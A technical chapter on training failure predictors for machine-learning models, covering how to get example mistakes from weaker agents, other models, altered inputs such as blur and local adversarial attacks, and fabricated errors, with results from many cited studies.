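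The benefit was less consistent for ensembles of five networks. The average error still improved in eight of nine cases, but AUPR-Error improved in only four. Averaging several networks may already provide some of the information that c contains.

Engineers could also use 1 − c as a graded target for a separate g, though Moon and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that c isn't strictly an estimate of a probability, because the predictions in successive epochs aren't independent. f classifies an image before training on it only in the first epoch, so the other 299 predictions are in-sample. c also gives mistakes that f no longer makes the same weight as recent ones. Moon and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 150. If f learned to read slanted digits only then, those digits would have a c of about 0.5 however well f reads them now.

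### Weaker agents

The shortage of errors is most severe for a reliable reinforcement-learning agent, a policy that has learned by trial and error. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing from a range of starting poses. Training took about 300,000 episodes, or attempts. Afterwards the agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 episodes would yield about three falls. In a second task, an agent drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall.

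Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor g estimates, before an episode begins, whether the agent will fail. They trained it on episodes from the agent's own training, so they needed no new ones. Its inputs are the starting pose or the shape of the track, how far the agent's training had progressed, and how much random noise was being added to the agent's actions. With the last two inputs, g can learn that a pose was dangerous for an early version of the agent but not for a late one. They discarded the start of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 200,000 humanoid episodes and the last 150,000 driving episodes.

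For the humanoid, g scores a new pose by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of the 32 most similar poses in its training data. If none of them is close, the score moves towards one half. That is a very high failure probability for this agent, so unfamiliar poses get some of the highest scores.

To search for a fall, they drew 10,000 random poses, started the agent from the one with the highest score, and repeated this until it fell. Across five agents, this took a median of 33 episodes, while random poses took about 3,100 times as many. On the driving task, where they drew 1,000 tracks at a time, the search took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Including the time to train g, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

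For the humanoid, about one in 33 of the top-scoring poses led to a fall, so flagging them would raise about 32 false alarms for every fall caught. But if that rate holds across the top-scoring ten-thousandth of all poses, flagging only those would catch about a third of all falls.

Finding one fall shows only that the top of the ranking is good. Uesato and colleagues also used g to estimate how often the agent fails, which is a harder test because every kind of failure counts. They accepted each random starting pose with probability √g(x), which makes the estimate least variable when g is exact, and weighted each fall by 1/√g(x) to correct for this selection. A pose with a score of 0.0001 has a 1% chance of acceptance, and a fall from it counts 100 times. A few such weights would make the estimates erratic if many real failures had very low scores, but the estimates were within a factor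 of three of the true rate 95% of the time after 15,000 humanoid episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000.

Uesato and colleagues say this works only if the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. In their simplest example, the probability of failure is d(x)·w(θ), where d is the difficulty of the starting point x and w is the weakness of the agent θ. If the weaker agent fails r times as often, g learns d from r times as many positive examples. An error in w multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the search. This product is a special case of the ranking condition, and they accept that it won't hold exactly in practice.

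They also tested reusing the old failures directly. When they restarted the finished humanoid agent from poses where earlier versions had fallen, it took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, and for one of the five agents none of the old poses led to a fall. The agent had therefore learned to handle most of the individual poses that once made it fall. Those failures were still useful for training g, because similar new poses remained risky.

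Earlier versions are not always weaker, however. Across 50 versions of the humanoid agent, the failure rate rose and fell instead of declining steadily. The two tasks are also favourable cases, because the donor and the final agent were the same network at points hours apart in training. An unrelated donor could violate the condition much more severely.

### Stopping training early to keep the mistakes

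A language model chooses its words partly at random, so engineers can collect many different solutions to the same problem, some of them wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this to train a verifier, which is a failure predictor with the score reversed: it estimates the probability that a solution is right. Their dataset, GSM8K, has 7,500 grade-school problems for training. The steps were:

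1. Train a generator, the model that writes solutions, for two epochs on the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one by whether its final answer is correct.
3. Train the verifier for one epoch on these 750,000 labelled solutions.

With one guess per problem, the share of test problems the generator solved kept rising over most of 100 epochs. But the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a model trained repeatedly on the same problems becomes overconfident, so its guesses become more alike. If a verifier were trained on guesses from such a generator, its training data would mostly be copies of memorised solutions, with few mistakes and little variety among them. Stopping the generator's training after two epochs avoids the worst of this shortage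 of in-sample errors.

This method also uses the weak model to solve new problems. For each problem, the system samples 100 solutions from the same generator and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Because the donor and f are the same model, the training errors are not ones that f has stopped making. The generator's single guesses are worse, but the verifier more than made up for this. With the full training set, a generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a single model with 175 billion.

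The mistakes are still in-sample, though, since the generator has trained on the problems. So has the verifier, which is trained on each one 100 times and can lower its loss by memorising the right answer instead of checking the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues say this is probably why the verifier didn't help when they had few training problems. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. They suggest that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse signs that separate one generator's right solutions from its wrong ones. If so, it may do worse on another generator's solutions.

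### Other models' answers

Language models also make it easy to collect mistakes from models built by other companies. *Generalized Correctness Models*, which found that models have little special insight into their own correctness, also tests the obvious consequence, that g could learn from many models at once. Its general predictor is Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the exam answers of eight models. For comparison, the study trained the same network on the answers of one target model only. AUROC on that target was:

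| Target model f | Target among the eight? | g trained on the target's answers | g trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | no | 85.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 87.6% | 87.7% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for borrowing mistakes from other models. The general predictor was trained without any answers from either model, yet it did as well as or better than a g trained on that model's own record. It had roughly 80,000 training examples against g's 10,000, but getting more mistakes to train on is the reason to borrow them.

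Much of what carries over seems to be knowledge of the subject. When g is given a question and an answer, it can use this knowledge to judge whether the answer is right, whichever model gave it. Adding the chosen answer to the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the single-model predictor's by 4. In the version given only the question and the chosen letter, removing the target model's name lowered AUROC only from 85.2% to 84.7%. Such a g is partly judging the answer from its own knowledge, so it can work even if the donors' mistakes differ from f's. A g for a steering network or a humanoid may have no comparable knowledge to use.

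The ranking of answers also carried over to new questions better than the calibration did. A general predictor trained on MMLU's exam questions had an AUROC of 89.6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, about the same as the 89.5% of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. But its scores differed from the actual rates of correct answers by 10.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating the general predictor on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its average gap to 3.1 points.

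### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If g judges answers by its own knowledge, it will miss mistakes that it would make itself. So when another model shares many mistakes with the target model, its errors are more useful for training g, but it is worse at checking the target model's answers.

Two accurate models are both right on most questions, so raw agreement overstates how similar they are. Error consistency corrects for this. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, the share of questions on which they are both right or both wrong is E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If the observed share is O, error consistency is (O − E)/(1 − E). For two models with 90% accuracy, E is 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, error consistency is 0.67 and they share 70% of their mistakes, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

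Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model prefers and with what probability. They compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, pairing models of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

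This favours a donor about as strong as f, but it provides little evidence about weak donors, because Goel and colleagues compared models within the same band of accuracy. A strong donor also makes few mistakes, although each one is more likely to be relevant.

They also found that similarity between models can bias a second opinion. They asked nine language models to judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Training the judges on records of right and wrong answers, which was not done here, might reduce the bias.

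Models that tend to choose the same wrong answer can still fail on different questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a benchmark question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the best of the 15 models was right on 90.5% of questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So some other model was right on about five-sixths of the questions the best model got wrong. Errors taken from one of the other 14 models could therefore leave out quite a few of the best model's mistakes.

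Some mistakes that all models share probably come from faults in the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models it tested failed on 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions, and lists flawed questions as one possible reason. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Guo's finding that most ImageNet images that every classifier gets wrong are mislabelled. Engineers who keep only the mistakes that many donor models agree on will therefore collect many label errors.

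### Mistakes that a weaker model doesn't make

Stronger models also make different kinds of mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check one another's solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The study didn't train its checkers on weak models' mistakes, but training g on them would presumably teach it to look for visible slips, which strong models make less often.

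A closer parallel comes from reinforcement learning, where one model scores a language model's solutions while the language model keeps changing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such scoring models, reports that one step-by-step scorer became less accurate as the language model kept training. It also describes a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training on a weak donor could cause the same fault. The donor gets nearly every hard problem wrong, so g can learn to flag hard problems instead of wrong answers.

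A weaker donor therefore supplies too many mistakes of the kinds that more training fixes. For an image classifier, these probably include confusions between classes that f learns to separate late, and some of the mistakes on rare subgroups. Engineers can correct for this fairly easily because f makes plenty of correct predictions. In the post office's table, f reads 597 of 600 new slanted digits correctly. If g's training data includes those results and an input that shows which model made each prediction, g can learn that f rarely misreads slanted digits.

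The same remedy doesn't work for mistakes peculiar to f, such as those caused by the logo. The donor read 98 of the 100 logo digits correctly, so g learns from the donor's record to predict success on such digits, and only f's own mistakes can correct that. A donor also can't supply mistakes on kinds of input that the labelled data lacks.

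## What does the predictor learn from altered inputs?

Engineers can fill some gaps in their labelled data by changing an input that f gets right and running f again. If f classifies a clear 3 correctly but outputs 8 after they blur the image, they have a new positive example for the failure predictor. The mistake is real because f made it, unlike a fabricated mistake, where the wrong answer comes from somewhere else. But the input is artificial, because no letter arrived with that blur.

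Altered inputs can supply almost any number of mistakes. A model that makes no mistakes on its training set still makes them on altered copies of it, and the copies don't need new labels if the original ones still hold. But the predictor g then learns mostly from mistakes on altered inputs, while it has to find mistakes on unaltered ones.

### Five kinds of alteration

| Alteration | Does the original label still hold? | What g may learn to detect instead of difficulty |
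|---|---|---|
| Mild augmentation, such as small shifts and flips | Usually, though a flipped digit may no longer be a digit | The empty border that a shift leaves |
| Corruption, such as blur or noise | Until a person could no longer read the image | The blur or noise |
| Mixing two images | Only in part | The faint second image |
| Replacement by an outlier image | No, because none of f's classes is right | The look of the outlier collection |
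| Adversarial change | Yes, if the change is small | The pattern that the attack leaves |

Mild augmentation produces few mistakes, because engineers usually train f on the same changes. In their 2024 comparison of confidence scores, for example, Zhu and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks on randomly flipped and shifted images. The few mistakes are probably informative, though. If f barely classifies a closed 4 as a 4, moving the image by two pixels may change the prediction to 9, while the same shift won't change the prediction for a clear 4. Shifting can therefore reveal difficulty that doesn't show in f's results on the original training images. Shifting can also undo a memorised label error. If a training image of a 4 has the label 9, f has learned to predict 9, but after a small shift it may predict 4. The engineers would then record a correct prediction as a mistake.

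Blur and noise cause f to make more mistakes. If they are so strong that f fails on nearly every digit, the mistakes no longer show which digits were hard before they were altered.

Mixup, the best-known way of mixing, blends two images pixel by pixel: x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂. With λ = 0.6, blending a 4 with a 9 gives an image that is 60% 4 and 40% 9. Neither "4" nor "9" is clearly right or wrong for this image, so e(x) has no clear value. Mixing is therefore better suited to training f, with a label blended in the same proportions.

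An outlier image belongs to none of f's classes, such as a photograph of a dog given to the digit reader. Every answer is wrong, so e(x) is always 1. Lahlou and colleagues left whole classes out of a fold model's training for a similar purpose. An adversarial change is a small change to an image that engineers compute from f's gradients to make f fail. A strong enough attack works on both easy and hard images, so the predictor also learns little about difficulty from the resulting mistakes.

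### How blur can become a shortcut

Suppose the post office has 10,000 labelled digits that f didn't train on. Its engineers run f on each digit and again on a blurred copy (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of digit | Number | Misread when clean | Misread when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed 4s | 200 | 60 | 160 |
| All others | 9,800 | 40 | 3,840 |

The blurred copies raise the number of positive examples from 100 to 4,100, about 98% of them blurred. The easiest thing for g to learn is to detect blur. A g that does only this gives every blurred digit a score of 0.40 and every clean digit 0.01, including a clean closed 4, which f misreads 30% of the time. A g that had learned only f's average error rate on clean digits would give the closed 4 the same score, so the 4,000 extra mistakes haven't changed that score.

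The loss function does little to correct this. Detecting blur lowers the total cross-entropy by about 2,855 compared with giving all 20,000 images the same score. Learning which clean digits are risky lowers it by only another 178. A large g with enough training would learn both, but a small g, or one whose training stops early, might learn only to detect blur.

A test on the same mixture would hide the problem, because the blur detector has an AUROC of 80% on the mixture but only 50% on the clean digits. The gap grows if the engineers discard the blurred digits that f classified correctly, which is tempting when the aim is to collect mistakes. Every remaining blurred digit is then a mistake, so the detector's AUROC rises to 99% on the mixture but stays at 50% on the clean digits.

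So engineers should keep the altered inputs that f gets right and measure AUROC on clean inputs separately. They could also make the shortcut useless by training g to rank blurred digits only against other blurred digits, and clean digits only against other clean ones. In this example, f misreads 80% of the blurred closed 4s and 39% of the other blurred digits. A g that learned this ranking from the 4,000 blurred mistakes would also rank the clean digits correctly. With real images, blur may not preserve the order.

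### Local attacks on a segmentation network

The most thorough experiments with altered inputs concern semantic segmentation, where f assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) built ObsNet, a failure predictor for street scenes meant to detect objects from classes that f was never trained on.

Like Corbière and colleagues, *Triggering Failures* attributes the shortage of mistakes to small held-out sets and accurate base models. In its supplement, when the base model f was SegNet, an older network, ConfidNet beat f's own top probability on one dataset, with an AUROC of 81.9% against 80.1%. When f was the more accurate DeepLab v3+, ConfidNet did slightly worse than f's top probability, at 80.9% against 81.4%.

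ObsNet's training works as follows:

1. Freeze f, so that its accuracy can't change.
2. Pick a random shape at a random place in a training image.
3. Change the pixels inside the shape so that f is likely to misclassify them.
4. Run f on the changed image and mark each pixel as right or wrong.
5. Train ObsNet to predict these marks from the image and from features inside f.

The third step uses the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel value inside the shape by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises f's loss. The altered input is x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)·Ω, where L is f's loss and Ω is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. Besnier and colleagues call this a local adversarial attack. The attack is local because an unfamiliar object also fills one part of an otherwise normal scene.

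They tested ObsNet with and without the attacks on three sets of street scenes:

| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | AUROC without attacks | AUROC with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | Animals pasted into real scenes | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| StreetHazards | Simulated objects such as UFOs and dinosaurs | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| BDD Anomaly | Motorcycles and trains, absent from training | 81.7% | 82.8% |

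The attacks helped on all three, by one to three points. How much they helped depended on where the engineers applied them. These results are for CamVid OOD, and the last column is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where lower is better:

| Attacked region | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 54.2% |
| Scattered pixels | 89.2% | 61.1% |
| Every pixel | 89.5% | 53.2% |
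| A square | 90.1% | 47.4% |
| All pixels of one class | 90.3% | 45.6% |
| A random shape | 90.9% | 44.6% |

ObsNet's training images probably lacked the right kind of error more than they lacked errors overall. Attacking every pixel presumably causes the most errors, yet it gained only 0.4 points, while attacking a random shape gained 1.8. This fits the earlier finding that wrong pixels are plentiful on CamVid. The images lacked compact regions where f fails within a scene that it otherwise handles well.

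ObsNet's access to f's internal features mattered far more than the attacks did. Without attacks, ObsNet's AUROC on CamVid OOD fell from 89.1% to 74.4% when the connections to those features were removed.

Besnier and colleagues tried to fix f's mistakes directly by training it on the attacked images, but its share of correctly classified pixels on CamVid OOD fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. Training a separate ObsNet leaves f unchanged.

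#### Does ObsNet detect mistakes or attacks?

The supplement also reports AUROCs on the ordinary CamVid test images, without pasted animals: 90.3% for ObsNet trained with attacks, 88.6% for ConfidNet and 84.4% for f's top probability. These results don't show whether attacks help with ordinary mistakes, because the comparison doesn't include an ObsNet trained without them. ObsNet is also larger than ConfidNet and reads more of f, which could explain the whole difference between the two.

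Besnier and colleagues also tested an attack on a square region of each of these images. AUROC fell from 88.6% to 86.8% for ConfidNet and from 84.4% to 82.5% for the top probability, but rose from 90.3% to 91.4% for ObsNet. The researchers say this is partly to be expected, because they explicitly trained ObsNet to detect attacks. The rise looks like another form of the blur shortcut. It would be welcome to an operator who fears attacks, but it means that ObsNet learned partly to detect the marks an attack leaves, rather than scenes where f is likely to fail. The gain on pasted animals and simulated dinosaurs suggests that ObsNet learned more than how to detect those marks.

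### Generated scenes in place of attacks

Another way to put a strange object in a street scene is to generate the whole scene. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) built Robusta, an image generator that turns a label map, which gives the class of every pixel, into a realistic picture. They added shapes of unfamiliar objects to existing label maps and marked them as "car", because Robusta has no class for such objects. They then trained ObsNet on the pictures Robusta generated from these maps.

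Their comparison used DeepLab v3+ as f and counted only pixels of unfamiliar objects as positive. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve for those pixels:

| Method | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards AUPR | BDD Anomaly AUROC | BDD Anomaly AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability of f | 86.60% | 6.91% | 85.15% | 4.50% |
| ObsNet without attacks | 94.96% | 10.58% | 87.66% | 1.01% |
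| ObsNet with attacks | 95.37% | 10.91% | 88.16% | 1.71% |
| Detector of generated objects | 95.91% | 13.58% | 92.99% | 2.45% |
| ObsNet with generated scenes | 96.27% | 15.60% | 96.86% | 5.53% |

Generated scenes did better than attacks on both datasets, and by a wide margin on BDD Anomaly. The attacks added only 0.4 to 0.5 points of AUROC here, less than Besnier and colleagues found with SegNet.

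The fourth row shows a network that Hariat and colleagues trained only to find the inserted objects. On StreetHazards, it came within 0.4 points of the best ObsNet. Much of the benefit on that dataset may therefore come from learning what strange objects look like, which has little to do with f.

On BDD Anomaly, ObsNet without generated scenes had a higher AUROC than f's top probability but a much lower AUPR, so few of the pixels it ranked highest belonged to unfamiliar objects. Many of them may have been ordinary mistakes, such as misclassified pixels on the boundary between road and pavement. ObsNet is meant to flag such mistakes, but this test counts them as false alarms, so the table can't show whether generated scenes make g better or worse at catching them.

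### Masked speech

SpecAugment, a standard way to alter inputs for speech recognisers, treats a recording as a picture, with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and blanks out strips of it. In *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) used it to make a recogniser produce more errors on its training data. They had trained the recogniser on 100 hours of read speech, blanking two stretches of time per recording, each up to 40 frames long. To train the failure predictor on the same recordings, they blanked ten stretches of up to 50 frames each.

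Li and colleagues' predictor has 0.4% as many weights as the recogniser. For each word or piece of a word, it estimates the probability that the recogniser got it right. To get the labels, they aligned the recogniser's eight best transcripts of each recording with the true one. They labelled matching words as correct and substituted or inserted words as wrong. Words that the recogniser left out got no label, so the predictor can't learn to detect them.

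*Effective Decoder Masking for Transformer Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) describes SpecAugment as "label-preserving". The label is preserved in that the speaker still said the same words, but if a blank covers a whole word, the recogniser can only guess it from the words around it. The predictor could then learn that words next to a silent gap are likely to be misrecognised, which is of little use on recordings without gaps.

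The predictor still did better than the recogniser's own probabilities. The area under the precision-recall curve for single words rose from 98.1% to 99.0% on an easy test set and from 92.7% to 96.2% on a harder one. Correct words are the positive class here, so even random scores would give a high area. On newspaper texts read aloud, a somewhat different kind of speech, the area rose from 93.5% to 97.0%.

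It's hard to say how much of this came from the masking, because Li and colleagues didn't train a predictor with the recogniser's ordinary masking for comparison. The eight transcripts also supply mistakes regardless of the masking, because at most one of eight different transcripts can be entirely correct.

The level of the scores was less reliable than their ranking. Normalised cross-entropy, which measures this level, is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for scores no better than giving every word the average accuracy. For words on the harder test set, it was 0.039 for the predictor and 0.139 for the recogniser's own probabilities. Li and colleagues then adjusted both sets of scores on separate development recordings, which raised these figures to 0.270 and 0.195 without changing the ranking. Anyone who trains g on altered inputs will probably need a similar adjustment on normal ones, because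 the alteration changes how often f fails.

### When training on outliers hides ordinary mistakes

ObsNet and Robusta are meant for detecting unfamiliar objects. Methods that do this can make it harder to catch ordinary mistakes on known classes.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, tested outlier exposure, a popular method that trains f itself. Alongside the normal training images, f gets outlier images, and training pushes it to spread its probability evenly over all its classes for each one. The outliers in this test came from a collection of 300,000 assorted pictures that contained none of the CIFAR classes. Using f's top probability as the score, AUROC for ordinary mistakes was:

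| Base model | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, with outliers | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| WideResNet | 93.1% | 93.1% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| DenseNet | 93.1% | 91.4% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

None of the six differences is an improvement, though two are too small to matter. The method works very well for its intended purpose, which is recognising images from unknown classes. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for that task from 89.9% to 98.0%.

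Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowers f's confidence in its correct predictions, which narrows the gap in confidence between them and its mistakes. It also pulls the features of each class closer together. That helps to separate a cat from something outside the known classes, but it loses information about which cats are hard to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues described a more basic conflict in 2024. The best rule for catching mistakes is to hand over inputs whose most likely class isn't likely enough. The best rule for catching unfamiliar inputs is to hand over those that are rare among known classes compared with how common they are among unfamiliar things. Suppose an input is a single number x, and two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 0, any answer is wrong half the time, but inputs near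 0 are fairly common. At x = 7, the odds favour the second class by over a trillion to one, but hardly any input from either class lies that far out. The first rule therefore hands over 0 and accepts 7. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar and spread evenly from −20 to 20, the second rule hands over 7 and accepts 0.

Mixing images has a less clear-cut effect. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with mixup. AUROC for ordinary mistakes, which measures the overall ranking, fell for all four, and for ResNet-110 it fell from 90.8% to 86.9%. However, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, which some operators would use, mixup reduced the share of that network's mistakes that got through from 45% to 41%.

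All these experiments changed f. Training a separate g on outliers would not change f's confidence, so the damage might be smaller. But g would still have a single score for both mistakes on known classes and unfamiliar inputs. If most of its positive examples were outliers, it could lower its loss mainly by learning to recognise them, as with blur. Engineers could avoid this by giving g a separate output for each and handing over the input when either output is high.

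#### The attempted repair

Zhu and colleagues designed OpenMix to use outliers without this side effect. It changes outlier exposure in two ways. First, it gives f an extra "reject" class, so f can put probability there instead of spreading it over the real classes. Second, it trains f on blends of an outlier and a normal training image instead of on plain outliers. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% outlier is labeled 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "reject". In use, the system ignores the reject class and takes the highest probability among the real classes as f's confidence.

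The reasoning is that ordinary mistakes lie close to the training images, whereas plain outliers lie far away. Blends fill the space between. With ResNet-110, the two changes had these effects:

| Training of f | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 94.3% | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Reject class, plain outliers | 91.2% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
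| Blends, no reject class | 87.1% | 93.8% | 82.5% | 72.6% |
| OpenMix (both) | 92.1% | 95.0% | 85.8% | 75.8% |

Training on blends without a reject class did worse than ordinary training. The blends' labels spread the outlier's share evenly over the real classes, so this method probably has the same fault as outlier exposure. With both changes, f ranked its mistakes better and made fewer of them.

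Even random noise worked as the outlier in a blend, although real pictures worked better. This supports the idea that training on inputs between the classes helps the predictor more than learning about particular outliers. As Zhu and colleagues moved the blends closer to the training images, the benefit first grew and then shrank.

OpenMix recognises unknown classes better than ordinary training but less well than outlier exposure, with an AUROC of 93.2% compared with 89.9% and 98.0%. It also requires retraining f, so it can't be used when the model has to stay as it is. But it doesn't need examples of f's mistakes, which is an advantage when f makes none on its training data. With a VGG-16 as f, it slightly outperformed ConfidNet, with an AUROC of 93.6% against 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% against 87.2% on CIFAR-100.

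### Choosing an alteration

OpenMix also raised the average AUROC from 73.3% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur, though it trains on blends and not on those corruptions. So training on altered inputs can help with other alterations too. It's safer, though, to choose alterations that resemble what will change in use. If the post office is about to buy a scanner that produces soft images, its engineers need blurred digits for training, and g should react to blur.

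Misleading cues are the problem that alterations are least likely to expose by accident. If f guesses a digit from the company logo beside it, blurring the image normally leaves the logo recognisable, so f still gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Engineers could paste the logo next to other digits, but only if they already suspect that f relies on it. The labels would still be correct, and f's mistakes would be the ones g needs to learn.

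Altered inputs can also misrepresent rare subgroups. Darkening daytime photographs gives g many more dark scenes to learn from, but real night scenes also have headlights, reflections and camera noise, and f may fail because of those instead. A few hundred labelled night photographs would show whether the darkened ones are a fair substitute.

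## What does it learn from fabricated mistakes?

Engineers can also pair a real, unaltered input with a wrong output from a rule, a person or another model. They can make as many of these fabricated mistakes as they like, even before f exists. But g then learns from mistakes that f never made.

For this, g has to read the output as well as the input. Suppose the post office pairs a clear 3 with the answer 3 (e = 0), and the same image with the invented answer 8 (e = 1). To tell the pairs apart, g has to learn to read digits, so it becomes a second digit reader that may well misread the same closed 4s as f. Fabrication is more useful when the output is long and checking it is easier than producing it:

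| Task | Genuine input | Correct output | Fabricated mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | A news article about football | A sentence with "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" | The same sentence with "Charlton coach Bordeaux" |
| Code | A request for the area of a rectangle | width * height | width * width |
| Translation | A German sentence about a train | "The train leaves at nine" | "The bus leaves at nine" |
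| Robot control | An instruction to pick up a cup | The gripper reaches the cup and closes | The gripper reaches the cup but stays open |

The football example comes from the training data of FactCC, a detector of factual errors in summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, made this data from news articles:

1. Pick a random sentence from an article. It agrees with the article, so it counts as correct.
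2. Paraphrase it by translating it into another language and back. The paraphrase also counts as correct.
3. Make wrong versions of these sentences by swapping a name or number for another one in the article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing "not".
4. Repeat or delete random words in correct and wrong sentences alike, because summarization models make such slips too.

This gave them about a million examples, half of them wrong, at almost no cost. They had tried paying people online to label real summaries, but the annotators disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable. Labelling is expensive in other fields too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewing code took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Running a real robot until it fails is slow and can be unsafe. A rule creates mistakes quickly and records exactly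 which word or movement it changed.

### Mistakes of the wrong kind

Whoever writes a rule chooses which mistakes it produces and how often, and f's own mistakes may be quite different. Most rules also corrupt easy inputs as often as hard ones, so g doesn't learn which inputs are hard for f.

FactCC did fairly well despite this. Kryściński and colleagues tested it on 503 sentences written by ten summarization models. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct sentences and its accuracy on wrong ones) was 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network trained on human-written examples from two related tasks, fact checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another, got only about 52%. But only 62 of the 503 sentences were wrong, according to *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022), so FactCC's score has a standard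 error of about 3 points.

Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules by studying the errors of real summarization models. Even so, most of the cases FactCC got wrong involved violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to produce with a rule.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compares fabricated and real mistakes on two datasets of news summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, summaries stay close to the article's wording, and about 14% of those written by models contained errors, mostly from shortening or merging sentences badly. In XSum, each summary is a single, freely worded sentence, and 60% of the errors made by BART, a strong summarization model, added information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's rules rarely produce such errors because they take replacement names and numbers from the article.

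Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on FactCC-style swaps and, separately, on poor paraphrases. For the latter they took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely to contain an error than the best one. The results below are for a detector that checks each pair of grammatically linked words and flags the summary if the article doesn't support one of them. The figures are balanced accuracy:

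| Dataset | Training mistakes | On new mistakes fabricated the same way | On real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Swaps | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Poor paraphrases | 97.3% | 72.1% |
| XSum | Swaps | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| XSum | Poor paraphrases | 97.1% | 53.0% |

On XSum, the detectors found nearly all fabricated mistakes but did little better than chance on real ones. The score on fabricated mistakes is also a poor guide to when to stop training. On CNN/DailyMail, it rose steadily while accuracy on real mistakes went up and down.

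Wrong labels may also have contributed to the failure on XSum. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported facts. Both fabrication methods start from these summaries and treat them as correct, so many of the examples with e = 0 were probably mislabeled.

#### Inserted bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports a similar gap in code. It describes a detector trained to find variable misuse, where the programmer has written the wrong variable name, as in "width * width". The training data contained equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly inserted bug. The detector was almost perfect on new functions with inserted bugs. On real bugs from GitHub, its precision fell by 7% and its recall by 56%. Precision dropped to 3% when the test data also included enough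 correct functions to reflect how rare bugs are in practice.

The loss of recall comes from the kind of bug, and the final loss of precision comes from the number of correct functions. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it won't recover the real bugs that the detector missed.

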